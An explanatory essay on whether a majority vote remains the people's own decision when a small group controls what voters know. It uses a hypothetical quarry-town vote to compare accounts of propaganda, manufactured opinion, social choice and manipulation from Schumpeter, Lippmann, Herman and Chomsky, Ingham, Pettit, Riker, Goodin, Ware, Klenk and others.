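# Propaganda, misleading information and whether a majority vote is the people's own decision

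## What it means for a vote to be the people's decision

Democracies treat a majority vote as an expression of the popular will, meaning what the people as a body want. Most of the rules that protect this link between the vote and the popular will cover who may vote, ballot secrecy and honest counting. But people's votes depend on what they believe, so a small group that controls those beliefs can change the result without tampering with ballots. Philosophers disagree about whether such a vote is still the people's own decision. Economists and political scientists have tried to measure how far this kind of control can go, and courts have occasionally had to decide what to do about it.

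The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* defines democracy as collective decision making with a kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage. That equality may be no more than one person, one vote, or it may extend to the discussion and coalition building before the vote. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether a vote is the people's decision in a town where everyone has one vote but a handful of people control what the rest hear beforehand.

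### A vote on a quarry

In a hypothetical town, 100 voters must decide whether to allow a quarry. Ten of them own the town's only newspaper and will profit from the quarry. These owners have read a study that found the quarry will pollute the town's water, but they keep it out of the paper. The paper's other coverage of the quarry, including the jobs, dust and lorries it will bring, is accurate. Everyone votes by secret ballot, the clerk counts the votes correctly, and the quarry wins by 65 to 35.

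If everyone had known about the study, the town would have voted 90 to 10 against, with only the owners in favour. The 65 who voted yes were therefore the ten owners and 55 other residents who would otherwise have voted no. The remaining 35 disliked the dust and the lorries enough to vote no anyway. Leaving out the study thus changed the votes of 55 of the 90 potential no voters, or 61 per cent. Researchers call this a persuasion rate, meaning the share of people who change their choice because of a message, among those it reached who were not already choosing that way.

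The owners got more votes than they needed. With 41 of the other 90 votes, they would still have won by 51 to 49, so they could have won while misleading fewer than half of their neighbours. If there had been thirty owners, they would have needed only 21 of the other 70 votes.

The result of 90 to 10 against is the informed majority decision, meaning the option that would win if every voter knew the relevant facts and kept the same basic aims. We can stipulate this result for an invented town, but researchers have to estimate it for a real one because nobody ever sees it.

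### Whose decision, whether it should stand, and whether it was good

People who object to the quarry vote may be making any of three complaints, which are easy to confuse.

They may mean that the town did not really decide. This is a complaint about authenticity. A choice is authentic when it is the chooser's own and not the product of someone else's control over the chooser's beliefs or desires. A group's decision is collectively authentic when its members could accept it as theirs after informed reflection. The 55 could hardly accept the town's decision as theirs once they had read the study.

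They may mean that the town should not have to abide by the result, which is a claim about legitimacy, the right of a decision or a government to be treated as binding. Legal validity does not guarantee legitimacy, and a legitimate decision may still be unwise. Or they may mean only that the quarry is a bad idea.

Whether a decision is good is a separate question from whether it is the people's own. If the study was mistaken and the water stays clean, approving the quarry was a good decision, even though the owners steered the town into it. If instead the paper prints the study in full and 60 residents decide that they would rather have the jobs, the decision is the town's own, but it may well be a bad one. Whether a vote should stand is a third question. There can be reasons to honour even a vote that the voters would disown: the town has signed contracts, nobody neutral is available to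 judge who knew enough, and the losers of any election can say that somebody misled the winners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related distinction for democracy as a whole, between thinking that it is better than the alternatives and thinking that people have a duty to obey what it decides.

The case is harder if the study got lost in the post and the owners never saw it. The town still votes 65 to 35 on the same mistaken belief, and the result is just as far from the informed majority decision, but nobody has controlled anybody. Someone who thinks a decision is the people's own only if they understood it will see no difference between the two votes, while someone who objects to voters being steered will see a large one.

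### Changing beliefs and changing aims

The 90 wanted clean water before the campaign and still want it. The owners changed only what 55 of the 90 believed about the quarry. We can check this by handing out the study and holding the vote again, and the result goes back to 90 to 10 against.

The owners could instead have spent ten years running stories in the paper about the town's proud mining past and the softness of people who fuss about rivers, until 55 of the 90 cared more about having a quarry than about the water. They could then have printed the study on the front page and still won by 65 to 35. The informed majority decision takes people's aims as given, so it would also have become a vote in favour. Anyone who used it as the only test would find nothing wrong.

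Not every change of aims is suspect, because rational persuasion can also change what people want by helping them to reflect on it, and this may leave them more autonomous than before (Noggle, 2021, *Manipulation in Politics*). Whether a change is suspect depends on how it came about, which is much harder to establish than whether a newspaper printed a study. Noggle also recalls John Kenneth Galbraith's 1958 complaint that advertising as a whole, rather than any particular advertisement, tilts people towards private consumption and away from public goods, a change with no single author or date.

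### Lying, concealing and drowning

The owners could have reached 65 votes in several ways by influencing only what voters believed. They could have lied by printing that tests had found no danger to the water. Instead, they concealed a relevant fact from the voters, which does not require saying anything false. They could also have published the study but undermined it, by running it on page 19 beside four commissioned reports that reach the opposite conclusion and then telling readers in an editorial that the experts disagree.

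One recognised propaganda technique is to overwhelm people with information. Noggle describes the political theorist Andrew Sabl's account of "overload", in which a team of political actors releases a colossal amount of information, then a slanted summary that serves the team. Sabl was thinking mainly of legislative procedure, which is so arcane that outsiders seldom have good reason to master it. Quaranto and Stanley, in *Propaganda*, give the example of the Russian station RT, whose motto is "Question More". On their account, a propagandist need not get an audience to believe anything in particular. Creating doubt is enough, and it is easier because it requires no specific claim that somebody could refute.

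The three methods leave different evidence. A lie leaves a false sentence that an opponent can quote and disprove. Concealment leaves no such sentence, and a reader cannot complain about a study she has never heard of. Owners who drown out a study can defend themselves by saying that they published it.

### Propaganda, misinformation and manipulation

Propaganda is organised communication meant to shape what a public believes or wants, whether by falsehood, selective presentation or emotion. Many theorists would find this definition too broad. Quaranto and Stanley trace a long tradition that defines propaganda by its defects of reasoning, though they add that it often looks like reasoned argument. Their opening example is Frederick Hoffman's 1896 book on race, which is full of statistics. Hoffman blamed living conditions for the troubles of European immigrants but ruled out the same explanation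 for Black Americans. The broader definition is useful here because, if propaganda bypassed reason by definition, that would largely settle whether a voter who responded to it had made up his own mind.

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. Disinformation is misinformation that is meant to mislead. Media capture occurs when a government or a small private group controls most news outlets through ownership, money or regulation. The quarry town is a small-scale example of media capture.

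Manipulation is influence that steers people without giving them good reasons, though philosophers disagree about the exact definition. The political theorist Robert Goodin used the term "putative will" for what a person would have chosen had the manipulator not intervened. For the 55 residents, that looks like a vote against the quarry, but only if "not intervening" means running an honest newspaper. If the owners had never run a newspaper, the 55 might not have heard of the study either, and might have voted yes out of ignorance. When voters have been lied to, it is fairly clear what to remove from the imagined case, but when information has been concealed, we first have to decide what they were entitled to hear.

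### Fraud, coercion and hidden preferences

The same 65 to 35 result could come about in different ways. The table compares them by what is happening among the 90 residents who do not own the newspaper.

| How the quarry wins | What the 90 believe about the water | What they want | How they vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud: the clerk falsifies the count | The quarry will foul it | No quarry | 90 against |
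| Coercion: the owners threaten to sack 55 employees | The quarry will foul it | No quarry | 55 for, 35 against |
| Preference falsification: in a show of hands, 55 fear their neighbours' disapproval | The quarry will foul it | No quarry | 55 for, 35 against |
| Concealment: the owners hold back the study | They know of no danger | 55 want the quarry | 55 for, 35 against |
| Changed aims: years of slanted coverage | The quarry will foul it | 55 want the quarry anyway | 55 for, 35 against |

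In the first three rows, the residents' preferences stay the same, but something interferes with how those preferences become the announced result. An honest count corrects the fraud, and a properly secret ballot removes most of the force of threats and disapproval.

In *Chameleon voters and public choice*, the economist Timur Kuran (1987) modelled an open vote in which people weigh what they privately want against social pressure and the satisfaction of being honest. They misstate their preferences when they benefit overall from doing so, so a policy that few people privately favour can receive strong public support. Kuran defines private preferences as the ones people would express in a secret ballot, and in the model secret voting removes the problem.

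*Threshold Disclosure in Collective Decisions* (Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht, 2026) measured this effect in a recent experiment with 298 Berkeley undergraduates. They voted on whether transgender women should compete in women's collegiate sports, and were told that the university's chancellor would see the totals. Most participants rated support for inclusion the more socially acceptable answer. Among students who did not abstain, 44.6 per cent supported inclusion in the group that voted in secret, compared with 63.6 per cent in the group that knew others would see their names beside their votes, which reversed the outcome. Abstention rose from 21.7 to 37.1 per cent. In a third group, a student's vote became public only if enough others voted the same way, and each student chose the threshold. Support in this group was 48.6 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from the secret vote.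 The researchers picked this campus and this issue because earlier work had found strong social pressure there, so the gap between secret and public voting is probably larger than in most votes.

None of this helps the quarry town, where the ballot is already secret and everyone votes sincerely. The 55 have no wish to stop the quarry, because they do not know what the owners know.

Gerrymandering can change the outcome of a vote without changing anyone's mind. If the town elected a council, for example, the owners could redraw the wards in their own favour. Noggle calls such tactics situational manipulation, as opposed to psychological manipulation, which works on what people think and feel.

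International human rights standards treat pressure on voters' opinions as a wrong distinct from force. In *General Comment 25 (57)* (1996), which interprets the right to take part in public affairs, the UN Human Rights Committee held that voters should be able to form opinions independently, free of violence, compulsion, inducement or "manipulative interference of any kind". It did not define manipulative interference. In the same paragraph, it called on states to respect the results of "genuine elections" but did not explain whether an election can be genuine after such interference.

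### Herodotus and Rousseau on the deceived people

The worry is about as old as democracy. Herodotus, in the *Histories* (Godley's translation, 1920), tells how Aristagoras of Miletus went looking for allies in a revolt against Persia around 499 BC. At Sparta he failed to persuade King Cleomenes. At Athens he made the same case to the assembly, that Asia was rich and that the Persians, who fought without shield or spear, would be easy to beat, and the Athenians voted to send twenty ships. Herodotus concludes that "it is easier to deceive many than one", since Aristagoras could not deceive Cleomenes but could deceive thirty thousand Athenians. (The translator notes that Athens never had more than 20,000 voters.)

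The story of Aristagoras is thin evidence for a general rule about crowds, because it involves only one king and one assembly. Herodotus also gives a rival explanation for the Athenians' decision a few lines earlier. The Persian governor at Sardis had told them to take back Hippias, their exiled tyrant, and they had resolved on open enmity with Persia before Aristagoras arrived. He misled them about how easy the war would be, but they already wanted to fight.

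Herodotus worried about bad decisions, while Jean-Jacques Rousseau worried about whose decisions they were. In *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau writes that "the people is never corrupted, but it is often deceived", and that it seems to will what is bad only when deceived. He separates the general will, which looks to the common interest, from the "will of all", which is merely the sum of private wishes. If citizens had adequate information and did not confer with one another, he argues, their small differences would cancel out and leave the general will. Factions interfere with this, and once a single faction is large enough to prevail over all the rest, the general will no longer exists and the winning opinion is "purely particular".

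According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many later writers have found the idea behind Condorcet's jury theorem in this passage. The theorem holds that if voters judge independently, vote sincerely and are each more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote among many voters is almost certain to be right. In the quarry town the voters are sincere, but they all depend on one newspaper, so their mistakes all favour the quarry instead of cancelling out.

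The quarry example also shows a gap in Rousseau's remedy, which was to have no factions or, failing that, many of roughly equal size. The owners are a faction of ten in a town of 100, so they could never outvote the rest. They win because the other 90 lack the "adequate information" that Rousseau assumed but said little about how to secure. His claim that the people is never corrupted is even bolder, since it means that deception can change a people's beliefs but never its basic aims. Joseph Schumpeter, writing in the 1940s, thought that politicians and advertisers manufacture much of the popular will itself. If that is right, giving the town the missing study would not be enough.

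## The argument that the popular will is manufactured

Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian-born economist at Harvard, made the best-known case that politics produces the popular will instead of following it. He set it out in *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy* (1942), a chapter of his book *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*. He rejected the view that the people decide issues by electing representatives who carry out their will. His argument has five steps.

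1. On the classical view, a democratic government carries out the people's will.
2. It can do this only if that will already exists. Citizens must know what they want, and must have worked it out independently of pressure groups and propaganda.
3. On most national and international questions, the typical citizen has only vague impulses and mistaken impressions.
4. Organised groups turn these into opinions, using the methods of commercial advertising.
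5. The people's will is therefore largely "the product and not the motive power" of politics, and the classical view is false.

Philosophers such as Assaf Sharon still argue that the popular will must be independent of rulers, because voters cannot hold rulers to account if the rulers have manufactured that will.

To support the third step, Schumpeter compares politics with bridge. He argues that citizens put less effort into thinking about foreign policy than into a hand of cards, because only the card game gives them a definite task and immediate consequences for each mistake. Even a lawyer who studies a brief with great care will read the political news carelessly. Schumpeter thought that information was plentiful but that people did not absorb it. In the quarry town, the problem was instead that the newspaper's owners hid the study, though Schumpeter would have expected many residents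 to skip it even if the paper had printed it.

He granted that people have fairly definite wishes about matters they know without a newspaper's help, local affairs, and anything that directly affects their income, though on income they tend to vote for short-run gains. Residents of the quarry town could judge the dust and the lorries for themselves, but they could not see future water pollution, so even on a local question they depended on the paper.

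The fourth step relies on a similarity between politicians and advertisers, who both repeat assertions, build pleasant associations and avoid awkward subjects. But shoppers can try a product for themselves, so a pretty girl on a poster cannot sell a bad cigarette for ever. Voters lack this protection because a country can seldom try out a war or a tariff at little risk, and the effects are hard to judge afterwards. The cigarette is a poor example, since smokers could not taste the harm it did them. Schumpeter also thought that honest people routinely keep back inconvenient facts. He called selective but accurate information "an attempt to lie by speaking the truth", which fits the quarry owners' newspaper well.

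### Where Schumpeter's argument is weak

Schumpeter's argument depends on a distinction between a genuine and a manufactured will that he never supplies. In a footnote, he defines propaganda as presenting facts and arguments in order to influence people in a definite direction, with no distortion implied. If an independent will must be free of all such influence, someone persuaded by a truthful lecture has no will of her own, and no electorate could have an independent will. In another footnote, he concedes that genuine wishes are themselves partly the result of past propaganda. He admits that the line between a genuine and a manufactured will is difficult to draw, and relies on common sense.

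His evidence is also thin. He cites economists' observations of shoppers and Gustave Le Bon's psychology of crowds, which he grants Le Bon overstated on a narrow factual basis. He does not measure how many voters a campaign can move. He accepts that manipulation has limits and that public opinion may become quite shrewd over time, but he replies that history consists of short-run situations, in which people can be fooled step by step into something they do not want. That is a good answer for a war, but a weaker one for a tax, because the next parliament can repeal it.

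Schumpeter concluded that we should redefine democracy as a system in which people gain the power to decide by competing for votes. Under this definition, manufactured opinion is an ordinary part of democracy. He included even competition resembling what economists call "unfair" or "fraudulent", because he thought that excluding it would leave an ideal that no country meets. He added that everyone is free to compete for leadership in the sense that everyone is free to start another textile mill. That kind of freedom does little to provide competing news in a town that can support only one newspaper.

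### Lippmann, Bernays, and Herman and Chomsky

Twenty years earlier, in *Public Opinion* (1922), the American journalist Walter Lippmann had described how opinion can go wrong without anybody planning it. The book begins with an island where English, French and German residents stayed friends for six weeks after their countries had gone to war in 1914, because the mail steamer had not arrived. People act on the pictures of the world in their heads, he argues, and those pictures come from news that must leave most things out and from stereotypes that fill the gaps. Anyone who controls access to the facts can exploit this, a practice Lippmann called the "manufacture of consent". He was writing soon after the First World War, when, according to The Bulwark's *Public Opinion at 100*, the British government and press had worked together to spread lies, including stories of German "corpse factories".

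Lippmann wanted independent experts to establish the facts, mainly for the officials who make decisions. The philosopher John Dewey objected that experts cut off from the public would become a class with private interests and private knowledge. This is the main difficulty with Lippmann's remedy. In the quarry town, engineers would run the study instead of the newspaper's owners, and the residents would have to trust that the engineers owned no shares in the quarry.

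Edward Bernays, a public relations consultant, drew on the same ideas in *Propaganda* (1928) but was cheerful about them. He wrote that an "invisible government" of persuaders shapes people's tastes and opinions, and that a mass democracy needs this to run smoothly. In one of his examples, a clever piano salesman gets architects and fashionable hosts to make the music room a normal part of a house, rather than urging people to buy pianos as a clumsy salesman would. A man who now has a music room then thinks of buying a piano as "his own idea". Giving people a missing fact cannot undo this kind of persuasion, because it changes what they want.

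The main objection to Bernays is that he was selling the service whose power he described. His evidence is largely a series of successful campaigns, several of them his own, and he gives no count of the failures. He also wrote that society consents to having its choices narrowed in this way, but it is hard to explain how people could consent to a government they cannot see.

Edward Herman, an economist, and Noam Chomsky, the linguist, took Lippmann's phrase for the title of *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), their book on the American news media. They argued that news passes through five filters:

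- The main outlets belong to large companies that exist to make a profit.
- Advertisers provide most of the income, so outlets avoid driving them away.
- Reporters need a steady and cheap supply of stories, and get it from government, business and the experts whom these two fund or approve.
- Powerful groups can answer unwelcome stories with complaints, lawsuits and organised pressure, which the book calls "flak".
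- Anticommunism gave editors a ready reason to dismiss some critics and believe others.

In Herman and Chomsky's model, no central censor has to give orders. Journalists who fit in get hired and promoted, and they can sincerely believe that they write what they like. To test the model, Herman and Chomsky compared similar events and found that major American outlets gave more coverage to one priest murdered by the Polish secret police in 1984 than to 100 church people killed in Latin American states friendly to Washington.

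That comparison is good evidence of what the outlets printed, but it does not show what readers believed as a result, let alone how they voted. Herman and Chomsky themselves said that their model described how the media behaved, not what effects it had. Critics also complain that the model is hard to refute. When the press attacked the conduct of the Vietnam War, for example, Herman and Chomsky could reply that the elite was itself divided.

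Bernays's account requires someone with a plan, and Schumpeter's fourth step usually involves such a person, but Herman and Chomsky's account works without one. On their account, the study in the quarry town could go unreported because the quarry company buys the back page every week and the paper's only reporter gets his stories from the company's press officer. The residents would vote on the same mistaken belief, even if no one in the newsroom had ever decided to mislead them.

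### Whether suggestible voters can still rule

In *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy* (2016), the political theorist Sean Ingham accepts Schumpeter's low opinion of voters for the sake of argument but denies that Schumpeter's conclusion follows. On Ingham's definition, the people control policy if the government would enact whichever policy they collectively wanted, regardless of where their will came from.

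He imagines an autocrat who asks an adviser how a policy will affect unemployment. The adviser is persuasive enough to make the autocrat believe anything about that effect. The autocrat still controls the policy, because it goes ahead if he wants it and not otherwise. This is why the adviser deceives him rather than somebody else. The same reasoning applies to voters who have no opinions. An autocrat who takes no interest in the central bank still controls it if the central banker would obey him for fear of dismissal.

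Ingham concedes that this kind of control may not be worth much. Someone who knows nothing about finance can have full control of his investments while a dishonest adviser ruins his chance of retiring early. In the same way, the quarry town controls whether it has a quarry but has lost control of whether its water is clean.

He therefore considers a stricter standard, under which the people rule only if they control policy and nobody else controls their will. If the adviser could make the autocrat want any policy the adviser chose, we might well say the adviser was the real ruler. Ingham replies that politicians influence opinion without controlling it to this degree. He cites an experiment in which the political scientist John Bullock told Americans, falsely, that the Republican Party supported expanding Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. More Republicans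 then supported the expansion. Ingham suggests that voters treat their party's position as a clue to what a policy involves. A party that often abused this trust would lose it, and the influence of rival parties may cancel out. Some party should also be able to win votes by opposing a policy that had no real support. He compares politicians with producers in a competitive market, who cannot fix the price as a group.

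This defence works only if officials respond to what voters want and parties really compete. Ingham states both conditions, and he calls the link between competition and uncontrolled opinion a plausible conjecture. Rival parties must also know the relevant facts. An opposition party in the quarry town could not have campaigned on a study that only the owners had read.

The owners meet Ingham's own test for control, at least on this question, because the result follows their wishes whether or not they want the quarry. They wanted it, so they held back the study, and the town voted 65 to 35 in favour. If they had wanted to stop it, they could have printed the study, and the other 90 residents would have voted against the quarry.

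Ingham argues that a country can have popular rule despite "limited and occasional manipulation", just as an autocrat whose advisers sometimes fool him is still an autocrat. That seems right about a system of government over many years. But a small amount of manipulation is enough to reverse a vote of 51 to 49, so the people could rule in general without having made that particular decision.

Ingham also gives a reason not to rely solely on the informed majority decision. The political scientist John Zaller defined elite domination as getting people to hold opinions they would not hold if they had the best available information. Ingham points out that, by this definition, an elite with unlimited power over opinion would not dominate anyone as long as it chose to lead people to the opinions they would hold if well informed. A quarry town with a kind newspaper owner would reach the informed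 majority decision every time, but this would depend entirely on the owner staying kind.

### Pettit on constitutional limits and contestation

Philip Pettit concedes more to Schumpeter. He is a philosopher in the republican tradition, which understands freedom as not being subject to another's will. In *Democracy Before, In, and After Schumpeter* (2017), he agrees that people's preferences are "too messy and too manipulable" for mass democracy to promote a common will as Schumpeter defined it, but not that this reduces democracy to elections. In *The what, the why and the how of democracy* (2025), he notes that the word "democracy" took on its purely electoral sense only in the mid-nineteenth century.

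Pettit's alternative depends on separating influence from control. Pettit (2015) observes in *Three Mistakes about Democracy* that someone waving at cars at a busy junction will influence the traffic, but only a police officer can direct it. Schumpeter's voters are like the person waving. To have control, Pettit argues, people must be able to hold the government to standards that the whole community shares. Such standards develop because people who argue about policy in public need some common ground to argue from. These standards rule out many policies before any vote. Citizens enforce them by protesting and going to court, with help from unelected auditors, statisticians, ombudsmen and judges who work under public rules. He compares the people to a cowboy who rides behind the herd and acts only when an animal strays.

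Pettit's approach suits the quarry town because clean water was already a shared standard there. An official with a duty to publish environmental studies could have made the facts public, and so could a judge hearing a resident's objection. Pettit's approach needs one well-placed person to notice the problem, whereas the classical democrat Schumpeter describes needs a majority to have studied it.

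But somebody still has to find out. Pettit expects shared standards to shape what governments do unless lobby groups have "hidden or deceptive modes of influence" on those in power. The quarry owners' concealment was this kind of influence, although they used it on voters rather than officials. The approach also offers less protection when propaganda changes people's aims. After ten years of stories about the town's mining heritage, clean water might no longer be a shared standard. A court would then have to choose between enforcing the old standard against the present majority and accepting the one the owners had created.

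### When there may be no group preference to distort

Schumpeter's critique depends on voters being confused. The American political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982) that the idea of a popular will fails even if every voter has clear and sensible preferences, because a group's preferences can be circular. *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (Ingham 2013) illustrates this with a country that must escalate a war, end it or carry on as before. Its citizens fall into three groups, any two of which make a majority.

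| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Escalate | End | Carry on |
| Doves | End | Carry on | Escalate |
| Centrists | Carry on | Escalate | End |

Suppose one majority prefers escalating a war to ending it, another prefers ending it to carrying on as before, and a third prefers carrying on to escalating. Whichever option the government chooses, most people would prefer another. If a parliament with these views votes on two of the options and then puts the winner against the third, the third option always wins. The chair can therefore decide the outcome by choosing which option to leave until last, without misleading anybody.

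Different voting rules can also produce different winners from the same preferences. In an example that Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, adapts from the political theorist Gerry Mackie, five people from a business school and four teetotal theologians must choose one drink for a party. Beer beats coffee by five votes to four. If people instead rank six drinks and each drink earns points for its place, coffee beats beer by 40 points to 25. People can then change the result without changing anyone's beliefs about the drinks. An organiser who wants alcohol can add wine, gin, whisky and vodka to the list, and beer wins by 61 to 56. The theologians can respond by insincerely ranking beer below the spirits, which makes coffee win again.

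Riker concluded that the result of a vote depends on the voting method as well as on what people want, and that we usually cannot tell when someone has manipulated the result. If he is right, there may be no popular will, in the sense of a single group preference, for propaganda to distort.

Critics have mostly disputed how often this happens. Mackie (2003) reviewed the historical cases that Riker and his followers cited and, by Dowding's account, argued that in each one either no manipulation happened or the evidence for it is very weak. Mackie also spotted an inconsistency, since a researcher who claims that someone manipulated an agenda must have a good idea of what the voters preferred. Ingham thinks Mackie overstates his case. In theory, circular preferences should be common when the options differ in several ways, as when a parliament divides a budget among three departments. Kurrild-Klitgaard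 (2014), in *Empirical social choice*, reports newer calculations in which such preferences are rather rare once some voters are indifferent or groups of voters think alike. The frequency is still uncertain, but it matters little for the quarry.

Riker's argument does not apply to a choice between two fixed options, because majority preferences can form a circle only when there are at least three. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, simple majority rule is the only method that always gives a result, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds in the right direction when someone changes sides. The informed vote of 90 to 10 against the quarry is therefore a definite group preference, which the owners reversed.

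The argument does apply to how the two options got onto the ballot. Ropponen (2019) points out in *Referendums and agendas* that voters in a referendum can choose freely between the alternatives but do not control what those alternatives are. Romania's 2009 presidential election shows how a two-way vote can leave out important preferences. Traian Băsescu won the final round against Mircea Geoană by 50.33 per cent to 49.66. Kurrild-Klitgaard describes an analysis of opinion polls by Warren Smith, who concluded that a majority would have preferred Crin Antonescu to Băsescu. But a majority also preferred Geoană to Antonescu, so the preferences formed a cycle in which a majority preferred another candidate to each of the three. The evidence comes from polls, and there may have been fraud in the official count, but the final round alone would not have revealed the cycle.

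If the quarry town had considered a third option, such as a smaller quarry away from the river, there might have been no informed majority decision for the vote to match. Whoever drew up the ballot could then have steered the result even if the study had been on the front page. Ingham's definition of popular control has the same problem, because it refers to what the people collectively want, and he sets circular preferences aside. Riker's argument still would not excuse the owners, because by hiding the study they changed which of the two options on the ballot each of the 55 misled residents preferred.

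## When influence on a voter's beliefs makes the vote no longer the voter's own

Ruth, one of the 55 misled residents, wanted the jobs and reasoned sensibly from what she had read. If her vote was not her own, it must be because of how she formed her beliefs.

Whether the owners manipulated her depends on what counts as manipulation, and Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, thinks that the subject still lacks a broad theory. The main definitions come apart even in ordinary political cases, such as these three:

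- A candidate tells voters, falsely, that her opponent voted to close the local hospital.
- The quarry owners keep a true report out of their newspaper.
- In 1964, Lyndon Johnson's presidential campaign ran a television advertisement, now known as "Daisy", in which a small girl counts the petals of a flower just before a nuclear explosion. The voice-over hinted that his opponent, Barry Goldwater, was likely to start a nuclear war.

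### Six accounts of manipulation

Robert Goodin's *Manipulatory Politics* (1980) defines manipulation as interference that is deceptive and goes against the person's putative (presumed) will. The hospital lie meets both conditions if the voter would otherwise have backed the opponent. Ruth's case is less clear because the owners printed nothing false. They deceived her only if running a newspaper implies a promise to report what matters to its readers.

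Daisy is an even harder case for Goodin, because it appeals to fear, and Noggle finds it hard to see anything deceptive in such an appeal. Cohen gives the general reason that some manipulation asserts nothing that could be true or false, so it does not seem to be deception. The philosopher Radim Bělohrad replies that manipulators always deceive people about their intentions, but Johnson's wish to win votes was plain to anyone watching. A better defence of Goodin might be that the voice-over suggested something about Goldwater that could have been false.

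Ware (1981), in *The Concept of Manipulation*, put the victim's lack of awareness at the centre. On his account, A manipulates B when four conditions hold:

1. A successfully changes B's tastes, lifestyle or values, the goods B chooses, B's reasons for choosing them, or the weight B gives to those reasons.
2. A restricts or "structures" B's alternatives so that B is more likely to choose as A wishes.
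3. B does not know, or does not understand, how A is affecting the choice.
4. People would normally hold a moral agent in A's position responsible for the results.

Ware's definition closely fits the quarry owners, because withholding information is his example of structuring. It also fits the hospital lie, because the voter gives weight to a closure without knowing that the candidate invented it. Whether the Daisy advertisement manipulated a viewer depends on what the viewer understood. Ware denies that a cunning child manipulates a parent who understands what the child is doing, even if the parent gives in. By the same reasoning, the advertisement did not manipulate viewers who saw that the campaign was trying to frighten them.

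Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, likewise define manipulation as hidden influence. Manipulators intentionally and covertly influence a person's decision by exploiting a weakness in how she makes decisions. They can do this by lying or by playing on her emotions or mental shortcuts. The influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily detect it by trying to work out what was affecting her.

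The owners' influence on Ruth was certainly hidden, since she could not have discovered an unpublished study by thinking about her own motives. Her only weakness, however, was that she relied on a single newspaper. It is uncertain whether this counts, because most of the weaknesses Susser and colleagues describe are biases, fears and personal circumstances such as lack of money.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk objects to the requirement that manipulation be hidden, because people sometimes manipulate others openly. In one of his examples, a man competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and makes no secret of his reason, until she relapses and he gets the job. Klenk also finds it odd that, under this requirement, a salesman's trick would stop being manipulation as soon as the customer saw through it, although the salesman had behaved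 in exactly the same way. That is a good objection to a definition of what manipulators do, but a weaker one if we want to know whether a vote is the voter's own, since that may well depend on what she noticed.

The political theorist Keith Dowding focuses on reasons rather than secrecy. He set out conditions that, according to Noggle, guarantee that persuasion is neither coercive nor manipulative. Persuaders must offer the reasons that convinced them, and must want to find the truth or reach agreement, not just to win. If they arouse an emotion, they must feel it themselves, and for the same reason. A politician fails this condition if he fears immigrants because they may vote for another party but teaches voters to fear them as criminals.

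The hospital lie fails Dowding's conditions because the candidate does not believe it. The owners wanted the quarry for the profits, so they also fail if they urged Ruth to support it for the sake of the jobs. If they kept quiet, the conditions do not apply to them, because the conditions cover only people who offer reasons. The Daisy advertisement passes only if its makers feared Goldwater themselves, for the reasons they gave the public. Dozens of people may work on an advertisement, and it is unclear whose fear should count.

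Dowding's conditions are also very demanding, since few candidates want their own minds changed when they go on television. The political theorist Nathaniel Klemp argues that much campaigning is "strategic persuasion", which is less admirable than a joint search for the truth but still legitimate. A campaign can therefore fail Dowding's conditions without manipulating voters.

In *On the concept of political manipulation*, Whitfield (2020) wanted a definition that leaves open whether manipulation is wrong. His first example is a candidate who misleads a voter about an opponent's record, but he also includes redrawn electoral maps and other tactics of the kind Riker studied. On his definition, manipulators try to make people want or do something other than what the manipulators believe those people want, using methods that obscure the manipulators' intentions and make those intentions deniable.

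This account fits concealment well, because an editor can always say that there was no room for a story. It also avoids part of Goodin's difficulty with the putative will, since we need to know only what the owners thought Ruth wanted, not what she would have chosen if her town had a better newspaper. But the Daisy advertisement does not count, because Johnson's intentions were obvious. Noggle also asks how plausible a manipulator's denial has to be, and to whom.

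Klenk defines manipulation as trying to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method while disregarding whether that method will reveal any reasons she has for doing so. He first called this careless influence, but renamed it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) because "careless" made people picture someone lazy rather than scheming.

The candidate told the hospital lie, and the owners kept quiet about the study, because each expected this to work. The Daisy ad is manipulative if the campaign chose a nuclear explosion because fear wins votes, but not if it chose the image to show people a real danger. The wording of Klenk's condition leaves a gap, however. It concerns reasons in favour of what the manipulator wants, and a newspaper that carefully explained the quarry's real benefits would reveal such reasons even if it left out the study. The condition covers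 the owners only if we treat leaving out the study as a separate act of influence.

The table shows whether each account treats the three cases as manipulation.

| Account | Lie about the hospital | Study left out of the newspaper | "Daisy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodin | Yes | Only if silence can deceive | Probably not |
| Ware | Yes | Yes | Not if the viewer understood the appeal |
| Susser and colleagues | Yes | Only if reliance on one newspaper is a weakness of the right kind | Not if the viewer understood the appeal |
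| Dowding | Fails his conditions | Fails them only if the owners also argued for the quarry | Depends on whether its makers shared the fear |
| Whitfield | Yes | Yes | No |
| Klenk | Yes | Yes, if the omission is a separate act | Depends on why its makers chose fear |

All six accounts condemn the lie. Ware and Whitfield deal most easily with concealment, and Dowding's conditions can miss it altogether.

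Klenk's definition is so broad that it raises a different problem. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a politician who discovers that voters care about the environment. She does not care about it at all, but she gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins. Klenk counts this as manipulation, yet her voters have sound reasons for their choice, and it is hard to see why their votes would not be their own.

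### Why persuasion does not have the same effect

Many people think that manipulation makes consent invalid, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that this view is widespread in medical ethics. A patient has not properly agreed to an operation if the surgeon manipulated her into it. Manipulation may similarly invalidate a vote, but we then need to explain why ordinary persuasion does not, since it also changes what people choose.

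Noggle answers that manipulation changes people's choices in ways that do not reflect facts or good reasons, so those choices express their deepest aims less well. If a neighbour had shown Ruth the study, he would have changed her vote as surely as the owners did, but she would then have been voting for the clean water she wanted.

Persuasion of this kind can appeal to emotion. Noggle mentions Churchill's wartime speeches and public warnings about smoking, which aim to stir people's feelings but do not seem manipulative. Fear can be an appropriate response to a real danger.

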